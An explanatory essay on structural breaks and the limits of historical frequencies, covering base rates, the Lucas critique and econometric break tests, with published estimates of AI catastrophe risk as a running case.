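# Structural breaks and the limits of historical frequencies, with the case of AI catastrophe

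## What a historical frequency assumes

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces a series of observations. The average may shift, a trend may change slope, the values may fluctuate more widely, or a type of event may become more or less frequent. Statisticians and economists study breaks because nearly all forecasting relies on past records, and after a break, part of the record comes from a process that has since changed.

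The same problem underlies a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from how often earlier technologies, or disasters of any origin, have killed very large numbers of people. Others usually accept these counts but think that AI has changed the process that produced them, or soon will, so that they no longer apply to the future.

### From a record to a probability

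Suppose a factory has had four serious fires in 100 years. Its base rate, the frequency of an event per year or per case in a chosen record, is 0.04 fires a year. To get a probability for next year, a forecaster treats next year as one more draw from the process that produced the previous 100. For longer periods, forecasters usually use the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently at a constant event rate λ, the expected number per year. The chance of at least one event in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt). At 0.04 fires a year, the chance of at least one fire within 25 years is about 63 percent.

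This estimate assumes that every fire was recorded, that the fires are similar enough to count together, and that one fire does not make the next more likely. An analyst can check these assumptions against the record, or at least look there for signs of trouble. The estimate also assumes that past and future years come from the same data-generating process, the mechanism in the world that produces the observations. The record can't confirm this, because it doesn't yet include the future years. Suppose the factory installed sprinklers after year 60, and all four fires happened before then. The rate was then 0.067 a year before the sprinklers and zero in the 40 years since, and 0.04 describes neither period. A longer record would not have helped, because although it makes the estimate steadier, it is also more likely to span such a change.

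Statisticians use the word stationarity for the assumption that the probabilities behind a record do not change over time. *Modelling our Changing World* (Castle and Hendry 2019) gives the version that economists mostly use. A series is stationary when its mean and variance are finite and the same at every date, and when the correlation between two observations depends only on how far apart they are. If an economy were stationary, an analyst would not need to know whether a run of figures came from 1860–1895 or 1960–1995. A stationary series can still fluctuate constantly, as a string of random numbers does. The economists' version is a little too weak for disasters, because a series can keep the same mean and variance while its extremes become more common.

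A regime is a period in which the parameters of the process (its mean, trend, variance or event rate) stay the same. A structural break ends one regime and starts another, and the break date is when this happens.

### One record, six continuations

An invented record shows how the kinds of change differ. A town logs the hours it spends without electricity each year, and the mayor counts any year with eight hours or more as a blackout year. The first six years average five hours (5.5 in the drifting version) and include no blackout year. The next six years could go several ways.

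| What happens | Years 1–6 | Years 7–12 | Average, years 7–12 | Blackout years, 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4, 6, 5, 4, 6, 5 | 5, 4, 6, 5, 6, 4 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Break in level | 4, 6, 5, 4, 6, 5 | 9, 8, 10, 9, 10, 8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Break in trend | 4, 6, 5, 4, 6, 5 | 6, 6, 9, 9, 11, 10 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Break in variance | 4, 6, 5, 4, 6, 5 | 5, 1, 9, 5, 9, 1 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Temporary disturbance | 4, 6, 5, 4, 6, 5 | 9, 4, 6, 5, 6, 4 | 5.7 | 1 |
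| Slow drift | 4, 6, 5, 5, 7, 6 | 7, 6, 8, 8, 9, 7 | 7.5 | 3 |

A break in level, which econometricians call a location shift, permanently raises the average from five hours to nine. The break in trend produces nearly the same six-year average, but if the trend continues, the town should expect about twelve hours in year 13, compared with about nine after the level break. The break in variance leaves the average unchanged but increases blackout years from none in six to two in six, so anyone who watched only the average would miss the change in the event rate.

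At the end of year 7, the town with the level break and the town with the temporary disturbance have identical records. One bad year, caused by a storm for example, fits both, and only later years' data can distinguish them. The drifting town poses a different problem, because no single year divides its old regime from a new one. Castle and Hendry attribute this gradual pattern to changes in technology, social custom and law, which usually take time to have their full effect, and to processes in which the effects of past shocks accumulate instead of fading. Wars, financial crises and abrupt policy changes tend to produce sudden shifts.

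Both the mean and the spread of a real series can change. Hendry and Pretis, in *All Change! The Implications of Non-stationarity for Empirical Modelling, Forecasting and Policy*, point out that the average age of death in London was around 45 in the 1860s and is now closer to 80. The spread changed too, since some Londoners of the 1860s lived to twice the average age and nobody does today. In one of their constructed examples, a series with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one shifts to a mean of −5. Most new observations then fall between three and seven standard deviations from the old mean. A forecaster still using the old distribution would see a run of freak events, though each is ordinary under the new one. The same applies to rare disasters, where, as they put it, "'once in a hundred years' can become 'once a decade'".

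Catastrophe records contain less information than the town's. The town has the hours as well as the blackout years, so it can see the supply getting worse before a blackout year. A historian of catastrophes has only a short list of dates with long gaps between them, the equivalent of the last column.

### The base-rate argument about AI

For *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters and kept the 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of the people then alive. Of these, 17 lasted under a decade and killed at least 1 percent (about 80 million people at today's population): eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of the 17 happened after 1500, which gives a base rate of about 0.02 a year, or two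 a century.

For larger disasters, Steinhardt assumed that above a death rate of 1 percent, frequency falls roughly in proportion to the death rate, so an event ten times as deadly happens about a tenth as often. Catastrophes that kill 10 percent of humanity should therefore occur about 0.002 times a year, which makes the chance of one in the next 25 years about 5 percent. That estimate depends on extrapolating from a fitted curve as much as on counting events, and it is affected by any errors in the medieval and early modern death tolls, many of which he says are guesswork.

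Steinhardt's next argument bears on AI. To the objection that modern technology makes old rates meaningless, he replies that "the mere presence of technology cannot move us far above the base rate". None of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe by his definition, and the technological disasters he looked at killed far fewer people than the wars, famines and epidemics on his list. So novelty alone is weak evidence of danger. This reply has some force, but it depends on how he classifies events, since a war fought with industrial weapons counts as a war rather than a technological disaster. He does allow that technology could directly cause a catastrophe in a large nuclear war.

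Steinhardt uses the base rate to find out which features of a new thing ought to worry people. The historical killers began at a very large scale, like a change in climate, or could spread by copying themselves, like a pathogen, or involved people acting in concert. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly to new data, and developers could probably train them to coordinate in far larger groups than humans manage. On those grounds, Steinhardt adds ten percentage points for AI, raising the 25-year figure from 5 to 15 percent. Two-thirds of his total therefore rests on a judgment about mechanism rather than on the historical frequency, which is the best-documented part of the argument.

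Steinhardt ran two standard tests for a constant rate on the number of catastrophes per decade from 1500 to 1900, and neither could reject one (p = 0.36 and p = 0.26). Failing to reject a constant rate doesn't establish it, particularly with so few events. Catastrophes look much more frequent between 1850 and 1950, which he suspects is an artifact of better reporting. Famines then fell from nine in the first half of the twentieth century to one in the second, and major wars fell from five to one. He calls his analysis inconclusive on whether the rate changes over time.

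Steinhardt also questions whether calendar years are the right unit of time. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate per doubling of output rather than per year, each recent decade should have had many more of them than a decade in the Middle Ages. He does not see that in the data so far, but whether a process is stationary always depends on how time is measured, and using calendar years is only a convention.

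Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) uses many reference classes instead of one long record of disasters. Each class is a set of past cases to which the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) might plausibly belong. Freitas-Groff estimates how often the members of each class ended in the equivalent of human extinction, a much stricter threshold than Steinhardt's. The estimates below are for a 50-year span.

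| Reference class | What serves as the frequency | Lowest to highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Extinctions per invention (none so far), with a prior | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
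| AI systems to date | Critical incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | Estimated odds for asteroids, supernovae, bioterror and the like | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The class averages alone differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Depending on how one combines and interprets the classes, Freitas-Groff gets a probability of extinction from AGI by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Each class also requires judgment. For example, the same fossils give different frequencies depending on which species count as precedents. About half of all megafauna (large animal) species died out soon after humans reached them, so if humans are the only relevant precedent, the frequency is 50 percent. If all eight great ape species count as comparably intelligent newcomers, it drops to 6 percent, because the other seven have driven nothing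 extinct as far as he knows. Counting all 450 or so primate species brings it to 0.1 percent.

Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side answers the other with precedents that suit it. Freitas-Groff grants part of the complaint, but answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which precedent a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. That is a fair defense of the method as a starting point, which is all he claims for it. But the method still needs the assumption that the sprinkler example illustrated. Steinhardt has to assume that future years will resemble past years, and Freitas-Groff has to assume that AGI resembles the other members of a class. Both assumptions are about the process that generates the data, and the count cannot confirm them.

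### What to do with the old rate

One response is to keep the old rate until the data justify rejecting it, as in an ordinary statistical test. In *Structural Breaks*, Bruce Hansen (2012) describes this approach for economic series. The analyst starts from the hypothesis that the parameters are equal before and after some date, and declares a break only if the difference is too large to attribute to chance. This keeps forecasters from being swayed by vivid stories about new eras, which people announce far more often than they occur. But if a catastrophe happens twice a century, forecasters may wait a long time for evidence against the old rate, because that evidence would have to come from further catastrophes.

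Someone who sees that the mechanism has changed may prefer to drop the old rate at once, as the factory's insurer would on the day the sprinklers went in. Hendry and Pretis come close to this view in economics, saying the assumption of stationarity "must be jettisoned" because laws, technologies and beliefs keep shifting the distributions. But knowing that a rate is obsolete doesn't tell us the new rate, or even whether it is higher or lower, since sprinklers and gunpowder both change the mechanism. This approach also needs a rule for which changes are relevant, and skeptics of AI risk object that no evidence could refute the claim that "AI is different".

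The remaining option is to average. A forecaster gives some probability *p* to a break having occurred and uses (1 − *p*) × old rate + *p* × new rate. With Steinhardt's rate of 0.002 a year for the largest catastrophes, a one-in-ten chance that AI has broken the process, and a new rate ten times the old, the result is 0.0038, almost double the old rate. If the new rate is a hundred times the old, the result is 0.0218, nearly eleven times the old rate. The difficulty is in defending *p* and the new rate, since the answer depends heavily on both and the historical record contains neither. Hansen reports a related compromise in ordinary forecasting. Pesaran and Timmermann found that, after a single break, the best estimate uses all the data since the break and some from before it, accepting a little bias in return for less noise. Hansen himself gives the simpler advice to split the sample at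 the estimated break and use only the data after it.

Choosing among these policies requires several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone. Economic theory can explain why a regularity stops holding when the people or rules behind it change, but it can seldom be used to predict the size of the change. Tests on long series can detect and date a change if there are enough observations before and after it, and a run of bad forecasts can be an earlier sign of one. Counts of rare disasters limit how high the rate could have been without producing more of them. How often comparable series have broken gives some basis for estimating *p*.

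Two cases show how people have handled this choice. In the mid-1980s the American economy's ups and downs became much milder, a change economists named the Great Moderation. The break was real, but many people drew the wrong lesson from it. Hydrologists must size dams and levees from short records while the climate changes, and they still argue about when to stop using models that assume the odds of a flood stay the same over time.

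For AI, data on capability and computing power are plentiful and can show whether progress has changed pace. Records of incidents and near misses are more closely tied to actual harm, but they depend on who reports what. Both are attempts to find an equivalent of the town's hours without electricity. Neither is a count of catastrophes, so inferring a break in the catastrophe rate from a break in capability requires a separate argument connecting the two.

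## Theory: the Lucas critique and why past regularities stop holding

Many regularities in economic data depend on how people behave, which depends partly on the rules they live under. If the rules change, people may behave differently, and the regularity may stop holding. This is the Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976. It is a reason to expect a structural break before any data show one, and it applies to every record that depends on what people expect, including records of accidents.

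### Lucas's argument

By the early 1970s economists were using large statistical models to advise governments on policy. Each model was a set of equations for household spending, business investment, wages and so on, with coefficients estimated from past data. To compare two policies, an economist ran the model under each with the same coefficients. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected to holding the coefficients fixed when the policy changed.

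The coefficients summarize people's decisions. A household deciding how much to spend has to guess its future income, and a company deciding whether to build a factory has to guess future prices and taxes. Sensible guesses depend on current policy, because it affects incomes, prices and taxes. When policy changes, people's expectations and decisions change too, and the old coefficients no longer describe what they do.

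Lucas argued that even an economist who knew the old coefficients exactly would mispredict the effects of a policy change, because the change alters the coefficients themselves. More data from the old regime cannot fix this, just as a longer record of fires from before a factory installed sprinklers would not show its fire risk afterward.

Lucas also had to explain why the models forecast the next few quarters well. He pointed out that forecasters ignored most data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and moved an equation up or down when its recent errors all ran in one direction. These habits make sense if the coefficients drift. A forecaster who keeps correcting for drift can predict the next few months well and still not know what a new policy would do.

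### The Phillips curve

Lucas's most important example was the Phillips curve. In 1958 Bill Phillips found that in Britain from 1861 to 1957, wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Many economists came to believe that a government could keep unemployment lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that unemployment would not stay lower, because people would come to expect the higher inflation.

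Lucas showed how this could happen in a simple model. Sellers in many separate markets each see the price in their own market. When it rises, they cannot tell at once whether demand for their own goods has grown, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which is not. They assume it is some of each and produce a little more. Averaged over all markets, this gives

output gap = *b* × (inflation − expected inflation),

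where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. (Lucas used output instead of unemployment, and the two usually move in opposite directions.)

Suppose *b* is 0.5 and inflation has fluctuated around 2 percent for so long that everyone expects 2 percent. The equation then becomes output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1. An economist who plots the data will find this line and may conclude that 6 percent inflation would keep output 2 percent above normal. Expectations never moved during the sample, so the data cannot show that the line depends on them.

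Now the government aims for 6 percent inflation. Output rises at first because sellers mistake the general rise in prices for stronger demand. Once they expect 6 percent, the line becomes 0.5 × inflation − 3 and the gain in output disappears.

| Actual inflation | Output gap when people expect 2% | Output gap when people expect 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −2% |
| 4% | +1% | −1% |
| 6% | +2% | 0 |
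| 8% | +3% | +1% |

Inflation of 4 percent goes with a mild boom in the old regime and a mild slump in the new one. The slope, *b*, can also change. In Lucas's model it equals β × *R*/(*R* + *G*), where β is how strongly sellers respond to a price rise they believe is specific to their market, *R* is the variance of prices between markets, and *G* is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If β, *R* and *G* are all 1, *b* is 0.5. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic and *G* rises to 3, *b* falls to 0.25, because sellers learn that a higher price usually means only inflation. An economist who adjusted for expected inflation but kept the old slope would still overestimate the effect of a surprise by a factor of two.

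### Autonomous relations and Fort Knox

Lucas himself said that little in his paper was new. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had already called a relation autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. Trygve Haavelmo, also Norwegian, explained the idea in 1944 with a car. By testing a car on a flat, dry road, a driver can learn precisely how its speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. That relation is enough for driving on that road, but it fails when a part wears out or the road climbs, while the physical laws that govern the engine still hold. Autonomy is a matter of degree. In the Phillips curve example, β is more autonomous than *b*, and *b* is more autonomous than the fitted line. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable over time because it depends on things like how easily producers can store their goods.

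Economists often illustrate the critique with Fort Knox, the site in Kentucky where the US government stores much of its gold. Nobody has ever robbed the vault, in years with many guards or in years with fewer. A statistical analysis would therefore find that guards make no difference, which implies that the government could save their wages. But robbers stay away because they expect to meet guards. The record is accurate and is a good guide to next year if the guards stay, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if the government removed them.

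The example is a little too easy, because everyone knows that thieves would try to steal unguarded gold. We know this from familiarity with thieves, not from the robbery record. Even so, nobody could predict from the record how many robberies would follow, or whether halving the guards would lead to any.

### Turning the critique into a test

If any policy change might alter any relation, people could use the Lucas critique to dismiss any forecast they disliked. To prevent this, the British econometrician David Hendry and his colleagues developed a testable condition called super exogeneity.

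An equation might explain how much money people hold by their incomes and the interest rate. The interest rate is super exogenous if an analyst can estimate the equation's coefficients without modeling what determines the interest rate, and if those coefficients stay the same when the process that sets the interest rate changes. Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998), in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, treat the second property, called invariance, as one of the central concepts for judging whether a model is fit for policy advice.

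To run the test, a researcher looks for dates when the process generating the interest rate changed, then checks whether the money equation changed at the same dates. If only the interest rate process changed, the critique does not apply to that equation for that kind of change. If both changed, the critique gains support. If the interest rate process never changed, the researcher learns nothing about the critique, however long the record is.

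### What the tests found

The first results went against Lucas. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited his paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Their own test of British money demand and numerous other studies they cited provided evidence against it.

The super exogeneity test may have produced null results because it was too weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique was true and made a substantial difference, and found that the test could not detect it in small samples. If so, we would expect most of the null results in the literature whether or not Lucas was right.

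Other researchers turned to American monetary policy, which had undergone a well-documented change of rules. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began to fight inflation much harder after Paul Volcker became its chairman in 1979. By one set of estimates, it raised interest rates by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by about 1.5 points between 1987 and 1997. According to the critique, "backward-looking" equations, which predict inflation and output only from past values and give expectations no explicit role, should have broken down.

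Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested this with quarterly data from 1966 to 1997. When they split the sample in 1979, the backward-looking equations showed no significant change (p = 0.35). A simple forward-looking model, of the kind economists had built to survive changes of policy, failed the same test with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. They kept the comparison in the published version, Estrella and Fuhrer (2003), *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*. The result is more awkward for Lucas's followers than for Lucas himself, because the simple forward-looking model fit the data badly even before 1979, and its failure may only mean that it described expectations wrongly. The backward-looking equations also showed a break, in 1983 (p = 0.02), when Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the break date from the data.

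In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002; journal version 2005) asked how large an effect economists should have expected. He simulated economies in which people look ahead, so that the critique holds by construction, and changed the central bank's rule halfway through. The changes were about as large as those economists had estimated for the Federal Reserve. He then fitted backward-looking equations to 240 quarters of simulated data, repeating the exercise 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules. A standard test for a break, set to give false alarms 5 percent of the time, detected a break in only 4 to 16 percent of samples, depending on the combination, with a median of 6 percent.

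A weak test could produce those numbers by itself, but Rudebusch also compared the average coefficients under the different rules and found that they differed little, so ignoring the critique would have made little difference in practice. The result depends on how strongly spending responds to interest rates. When he roughly doubled that response, the detection rate reached 45 percent in one case. He also objected that the model in Lindé's simulation matched real economies poorly and that its equations for consumption and money demand were too simple to be of current interest.

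Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that the standard test assumes the random errors in the equations are equally large before and after the break, which may not hold when policy changes. In their simulations, a firmer policy altered the coefficients and made the errors much smaller. When a test pools the errors of both periods, a real shift in the coefficients can then look like noise. Allowing for the change in error size raised the test's power, the probability that it detects a real break.

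| Simulated change in the central bank's response to inflation | Equation | Breaks detected, standard test | Breaks detected, allowing for changed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to strong, 82 quarters before and 61 after | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| Same | Output | 3% | 17% |
| Weak to strong, 150 quarters on each side | Inflation | 19% | 78% |
| Strong to stronger | Inflation | 10% | 23% |

With the corrected test, Lubik and Surico also found breaks in actual US data, in 1980 for the interest rate equation, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output. The timing fits the critique, but other changes in the same years could have caused the breaks.

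Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers simulated different changes of policy. Lubik and Surico assumed that the Federal Reserve in the 1970s raised interest rates by less than the rise in inflation, which lets inflation feed on itself. Rudebusch's method required a stable economy, so he raised the inflation response in two of the three estimated 1970s rules until they met that requirement, which excluded the most drastic version of the change. His finding of small effects is convincing for moderate adjustments, and the last row of the table is consistent with this. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) call an intervention "modest" if it does not noticeably shift people's beliefs about which regime they are in. Such an intervention does not set off the changes in behavior that worried Lucas. Old relations can therefore survive a good deal of ordinary policy,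 and are most at risk when people conclude that the rules have changed.

### Disaster records

How often a dangerous technology causes disasters depends on the technology and on how people handle it. Regulators inspect plants, operators take care because they fear an accident or a lawsuit, and engineers fix whatever caused the last accident. A base rate measured while these precautions were in place reflects them as well as the technology, much as the fitted Phillips curve reflected sellers' expectation of 2 percent inflation.

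Some records depend on human expectations much more than others. Beliefs about asteroids do not change their paths, so the frequency of large impacts is highly autonomous in Frisch's sense. The number of people an impact kills is less autonomous because it depends on warning and preparation. Wars, famines and epidemics depend on human decisions at almost every stage, and they make up the short list on which Steinhardt's rate of two catastrophes a century is based.

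Suppose chemical plants in some country have had ten serious accidents in 50 years, an event rate λ of 0.2 a year, with inspectors visiting every month. The government wants to halve the visits. Let *s* be the amount of inspection and *c* the care that owners take. The accident rate depends on both, and owners' care itself depends on how closely inspectors watch them, so

dλ/d*s* = ∂λ/∂*s* + (∂λ/∂*c*) × (d*c*/d*s*).

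The first term is the direct effect of inspection, and the second is its effect through the owners' response. Suppose halving the visits would add 0.1 accidents a year if owners did nothing. If owners take the cut as a sign that the danger has passed and relax, adding another 0.1, the rate doubles to 0.4. If they are alarmed and hire their own inspectors, who prevent 0.15 accidents a year, the rate falls to 0.15. The 50-year record fits both outcomes equally well and contains no information about either term, because inspectors came every month throughout. A test of super exogeneity is uninformative for the same reason.

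Decades without an accident can weaken precautions, because inspections start to look like a waste of money and anyone who wants to cut them can cite the low accident rate. Learning from accidents has the opposite effect. In commercial aviation, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and airlines and manufacturers change their equipment and training in response, so an old accident rate overstates the present danger. But this learning requires accidents that are frequent enough to study and small enough to recover from, so it offers less protection against a disaster that kills a large share of humanity the first time it happens.

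The same reasoning applies to Steinhardt's observation that no technology has yet caused a catastrophe by his definition. That record partly reflects the regulation, fear and luck that were present as people managed those technologies. Applying it to AI assumes that precautions will work about as well as before. They may work less well if developers race each other, or better if early warnings lead governments and companies to act sooner than they did with other technologies. The Lucas critique doesn't provide the figures needed to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, which are how often things could go wrong and how often safeguards would stop them.

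Lucas's examples show that, even in a field with good data, an equation fitted to past income can err in either direction, depending on whether households expect a change in income to last. When households learn of a permanent rise in income, they adjust their spending at once, and the equation at first predicts too small a response. When the government announces a temporary tax surcharge, they cut their spending by less than the equation predicts.

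The error can also be large. Lucas examined a well-regarded estimate of how much an investment tax credit would encourage companies to invest. The estimate treated the credit as permanent, but companies that expect a credit to end have a reason to invest sooner. Lucas put the true effect at about 4.5 times the estimate for a credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one, and about seven times for a credit that comes often and never lasts.

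Lucas could calculate those ratios because he had an explicit model of how companies decide and assumed a policy rule that they understood. When policy changes without announcement or pattern, he expected people to notice only gradually, and their behavior to change in ways that can't be predicted from past data. Safety rules often weaken this way, as inspectors' posts go unfilled and waivers become routine. A forecaster who learns of such changes has good reason to doubt the old accident rate, but would need a model of how operators respond to work out a new one.

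## Statistical tests for a break in a long series

The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect a break, but only data can show that one has happened. Econometricians have been developing tests for breaks since 1960. These tests are good at finding a large change in the middle of a long record but poor at finding one in the last few years, which matter most to a forecaster.

### The Chow test

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a date the analyst knows in advance. He asked, among other things, whether Americans' consumption still followed its pattern from before World War II (quoted in Whitby 2013, *Asymptotic analysis of the 1-step recursive Chow test (and variants)*).

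The analyst fits the same equation three times: to the whole record, to the years before the date, and to the years after it. Each fit leaves errors, the gaps between the equation's values and the actual ones. The analyst squares the errors and adds them up, which gives *S* for the whole record and *S*₁ and *S*₂ for the two parts. Two equations always fit at least as well as one, so *S*₁ + *S*₂ is never larger than *S*. The test statistic compares the improvement with the error that remains:

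F = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂) / *k*] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂) / (*n* − 2*k*)],

where *n* is the number of observations and *k* the number of coefficients in the equation. If nothing changed, F is usually around 1 or less. An analyst who declares a break only when F passes its 5 percent critical value will raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time, provided the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large throughout.

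The town that logged its hours without electricity makes an easy example. In the version with a break in level, it recorded 4, 6, 5, 4, 6 and 5 hours, then 9, 8, 10, 9, 10 and 8. The simplest equation is a constant average, so *k* is 1. Around the overall average of 7 hours, the squared errors add up to 56. Around separate averages of 5 and 9, they add up to 4 in each half. F is therefore (56 − 8) / (8/10) = 60, far above the critical value of 4.96 for a record this short. The same calculation for all six versions of the town, always splitting after year 6, gives:

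| What happened | F | Break in the average at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | No |
| Break in level | 60.0 | Yes |
| Break in trend | 14.4 | Yes |
| Break in variance | 0 | No |
| Temporary disturbance | 0.6 | No |
| Slow drift | 10.9 | Yes |

The test also rejects a constant average in the drifting town, which had no break date, so a rejection does not show that the change was sudden. The test misses the break in variance because the average stayed at 5. Hansen recommends looking for a change in variance by running the same kind of test on the squared errors. In the town with the variance break, that gives a significant F of 8.8.

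For a change in an average, the formula simplifies to

F = *d*² / [*s*² × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *d* is the difference between the two averages, *s*² is the variance of the yearly noise, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of years before and after the break. A break is easier to detect when it is large, when the series is quiet, and when both regimes are long.

### Searching for the date

Analysts seldom know the break date in advance, so they often look at a chart and test the date where the line seems to turn. The 5 percent limit on false positives then no longer holds, because almost any series has some date that looks like a break by chance, and the analyst has chosen the date for looking like one.

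An analyst with a 100-year record might test for a break at every year from 15 to 85, which makes 71 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level would be 97 percent. But the tests overlap heavily, because moving the split by a year changes little, so the true chance is roughly one in three, which is still nearly seven times the 5 percent the analyst assumes.

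Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to use the largest statistic over all candidate dates, but he could not work out how large it would get by chance. Standard theory does not apply because the break date has no meaning if there was no break. Donald Andrews solved the problem in 1993 with the sup-Wald test, which uses the supremum, or largest value, of the Wald statistic (a relative of F). *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003) gives corrected critical values. Those for one coefficient appear below, alongside the usual values for a known date in a long record.

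| Dates searched | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date, known in advance | 2.71 | 3.84 | 6.63 |
| Middle 50% of the record | 6.35 | 7.87 | 11.28 |
| Middle 70% | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| Middle 90% | 8.13 | 9.71 | 13.17 |

Searching the middle 70 percent of a series for a break, the usual choice, raises the 5 percent critical value from 3.84 to 8.68. The critical values in the 1993 tables for equations with eight coefficients were too low, so for ten years a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent had an actual rate of 8.4 percent.

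Even the correct critical values are derived for long records. Hansen tested a seven-coefficient equation for forecasting American GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest Wald statistic was 27, just above the 1 percent critical value of 26.72, with a p-value of 0.008. He then simulated many data sets in which the coefficients never changed, keeping the actual predictors and matching the size of the actual errors. In 10.6 percent of them, the largest statistic was at least as high as in the real data, which leaves little evidence of a break.

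The online textbook section *Nonstationarity II* tests for a break in a different GDP equation, which uses the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates as a predictor. The largest F statistic is 6.65, above the 1 percent critical value of 6.02. It falls in the fourth quarter of 1980, the same quarter as Hansen's best estimate. The two results are not independent, because both equations describe mostly the same GDP figures. The textbook also relies on critical values meant for long records, like those that overstated Hansen's result.

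Researchers usually estimate the date of a break by fitting one equation to the data before each possible date and another to the data after it, then choosing the date that gives the best overall fit. Casini and Perron (2018) explain in their review, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, that a longer record makes this estimate more precise as a fraction of the record's length, but not in years. Only observations near the break help to locate it, so another century of data at either end adds almost nothing.

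Hansen's 90 percent interval for the break date in his GDP equation ran from the second quarter of 1979 to the second quarter of 1982. An alternative method, designed to be more reliable for small breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which did not contain his estimate. For the much clearer drop in the size of GDP's fluctuations, Hansen's interval was six months long and the alternative method's was thirteen years long. An analyst who wants to match a break to a particular law or invention will often find several candidates inside the interval.

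### Running totals and several breaks

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from 1975 that does not require the analyst to specify a break. Each year the analyst estimates the equation from the data so far, forecasts the next value, and records the error, scaled to allow for the uncertainty of early estimates. The statistic after year *r* is the running total,

*W*ᵣ = (*e*ₖ₊₁ + … + *e*ᵣ) / σ,

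where the *e*'s are the scaled errors and σ is their typical size. In a stable series, positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and *W* stays near zero. After a shift they tend to have the same sign, so *W* moves steadily away until it crosses a boundary. In the town with the level break, the total before dividing by σ is 1.7 hours at the end of year 6 and 18.3 by year 12. A related test adds up squared errors to look for changes in variance.

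If the analyst estimates σ as though there were only one regime, the break itself counts as noise. In the same town, the typical deviation is 0.9 hours around the two separate averages but 2.3 hours around the overall one, and a bigger break would raise the second figure further. Casini and Perron describe simulations in which the power of a test with this weakness can fall to zero as the shift grows. They recommend Wald tests, which measure the noise after allowing for a break, and advise against tests that measure it beforehand.

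Several breaks can make one another hard to detect. Suppose a town's average rises from five hours to nine for a few decades and then returns to five. Wherever the analyst splits the record, at least one part mixes good years with bad ones, and the two parts may look much alike. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a procedure for handling several breaks in 1998. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimize the total squared error. There are more than 71 million ways to place five breaks in 100 years, but only 5,050 runs of consecutive years that could be a regime. A computer can fit each run once and then find the best combination.

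The number of breaks can be estimated by testing for a single break, then for another within each part, until nothing more is significant. Casini and Perron warn that this often stops too early, because a test for one break may find nothing in a series that changed and then changed back. They advise starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, typically five. It is almost as powerful as a test that assumes the correct number. Every regime must still last for some minimum share of the record, so the procedure cannot find a very recent break.

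### One break or endless wandering

A break can also mislead an analyst who is testing for something else. Economists often want to know whether a series returns to its trend after a shock or whether every shock moves it permanently. In the second case, the series has a unit root. In the simplest form of a unit root, this year's value equals last year's plus a constant and a new random shock.

If a series keeps returning to a fixed level, a forecaster can get a base rate by averaging all of it, or only the part since the last break if there has been one. If the series wanders without returning to any level, no past average is a good guide, and the forecaster has to start from the latest value.

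Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that a single break can make a stable series look like a wandering one. Standard tests compared a unit root with a return to one unbroken trend, and they could not reject the unit root if the trend had broken once. In the town with the level break, the first six years are all below the overall average of 7 and the last six are all above it, so the correlation between one year's deviation from that average and the next is 0.57. The correlation is −0.5 when deviations are measured from the separate averages before and after the break. Ignoring the break therefore makes the town's shocks look persistent when they actually fade at once.

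When Perron allowed for a break at the 1929 crash or the 1973 oil price shock, he could reject a unit root for most of the series he examined. He concluded that those two shocks had lasting effects and that the other fluctuations were temporary.

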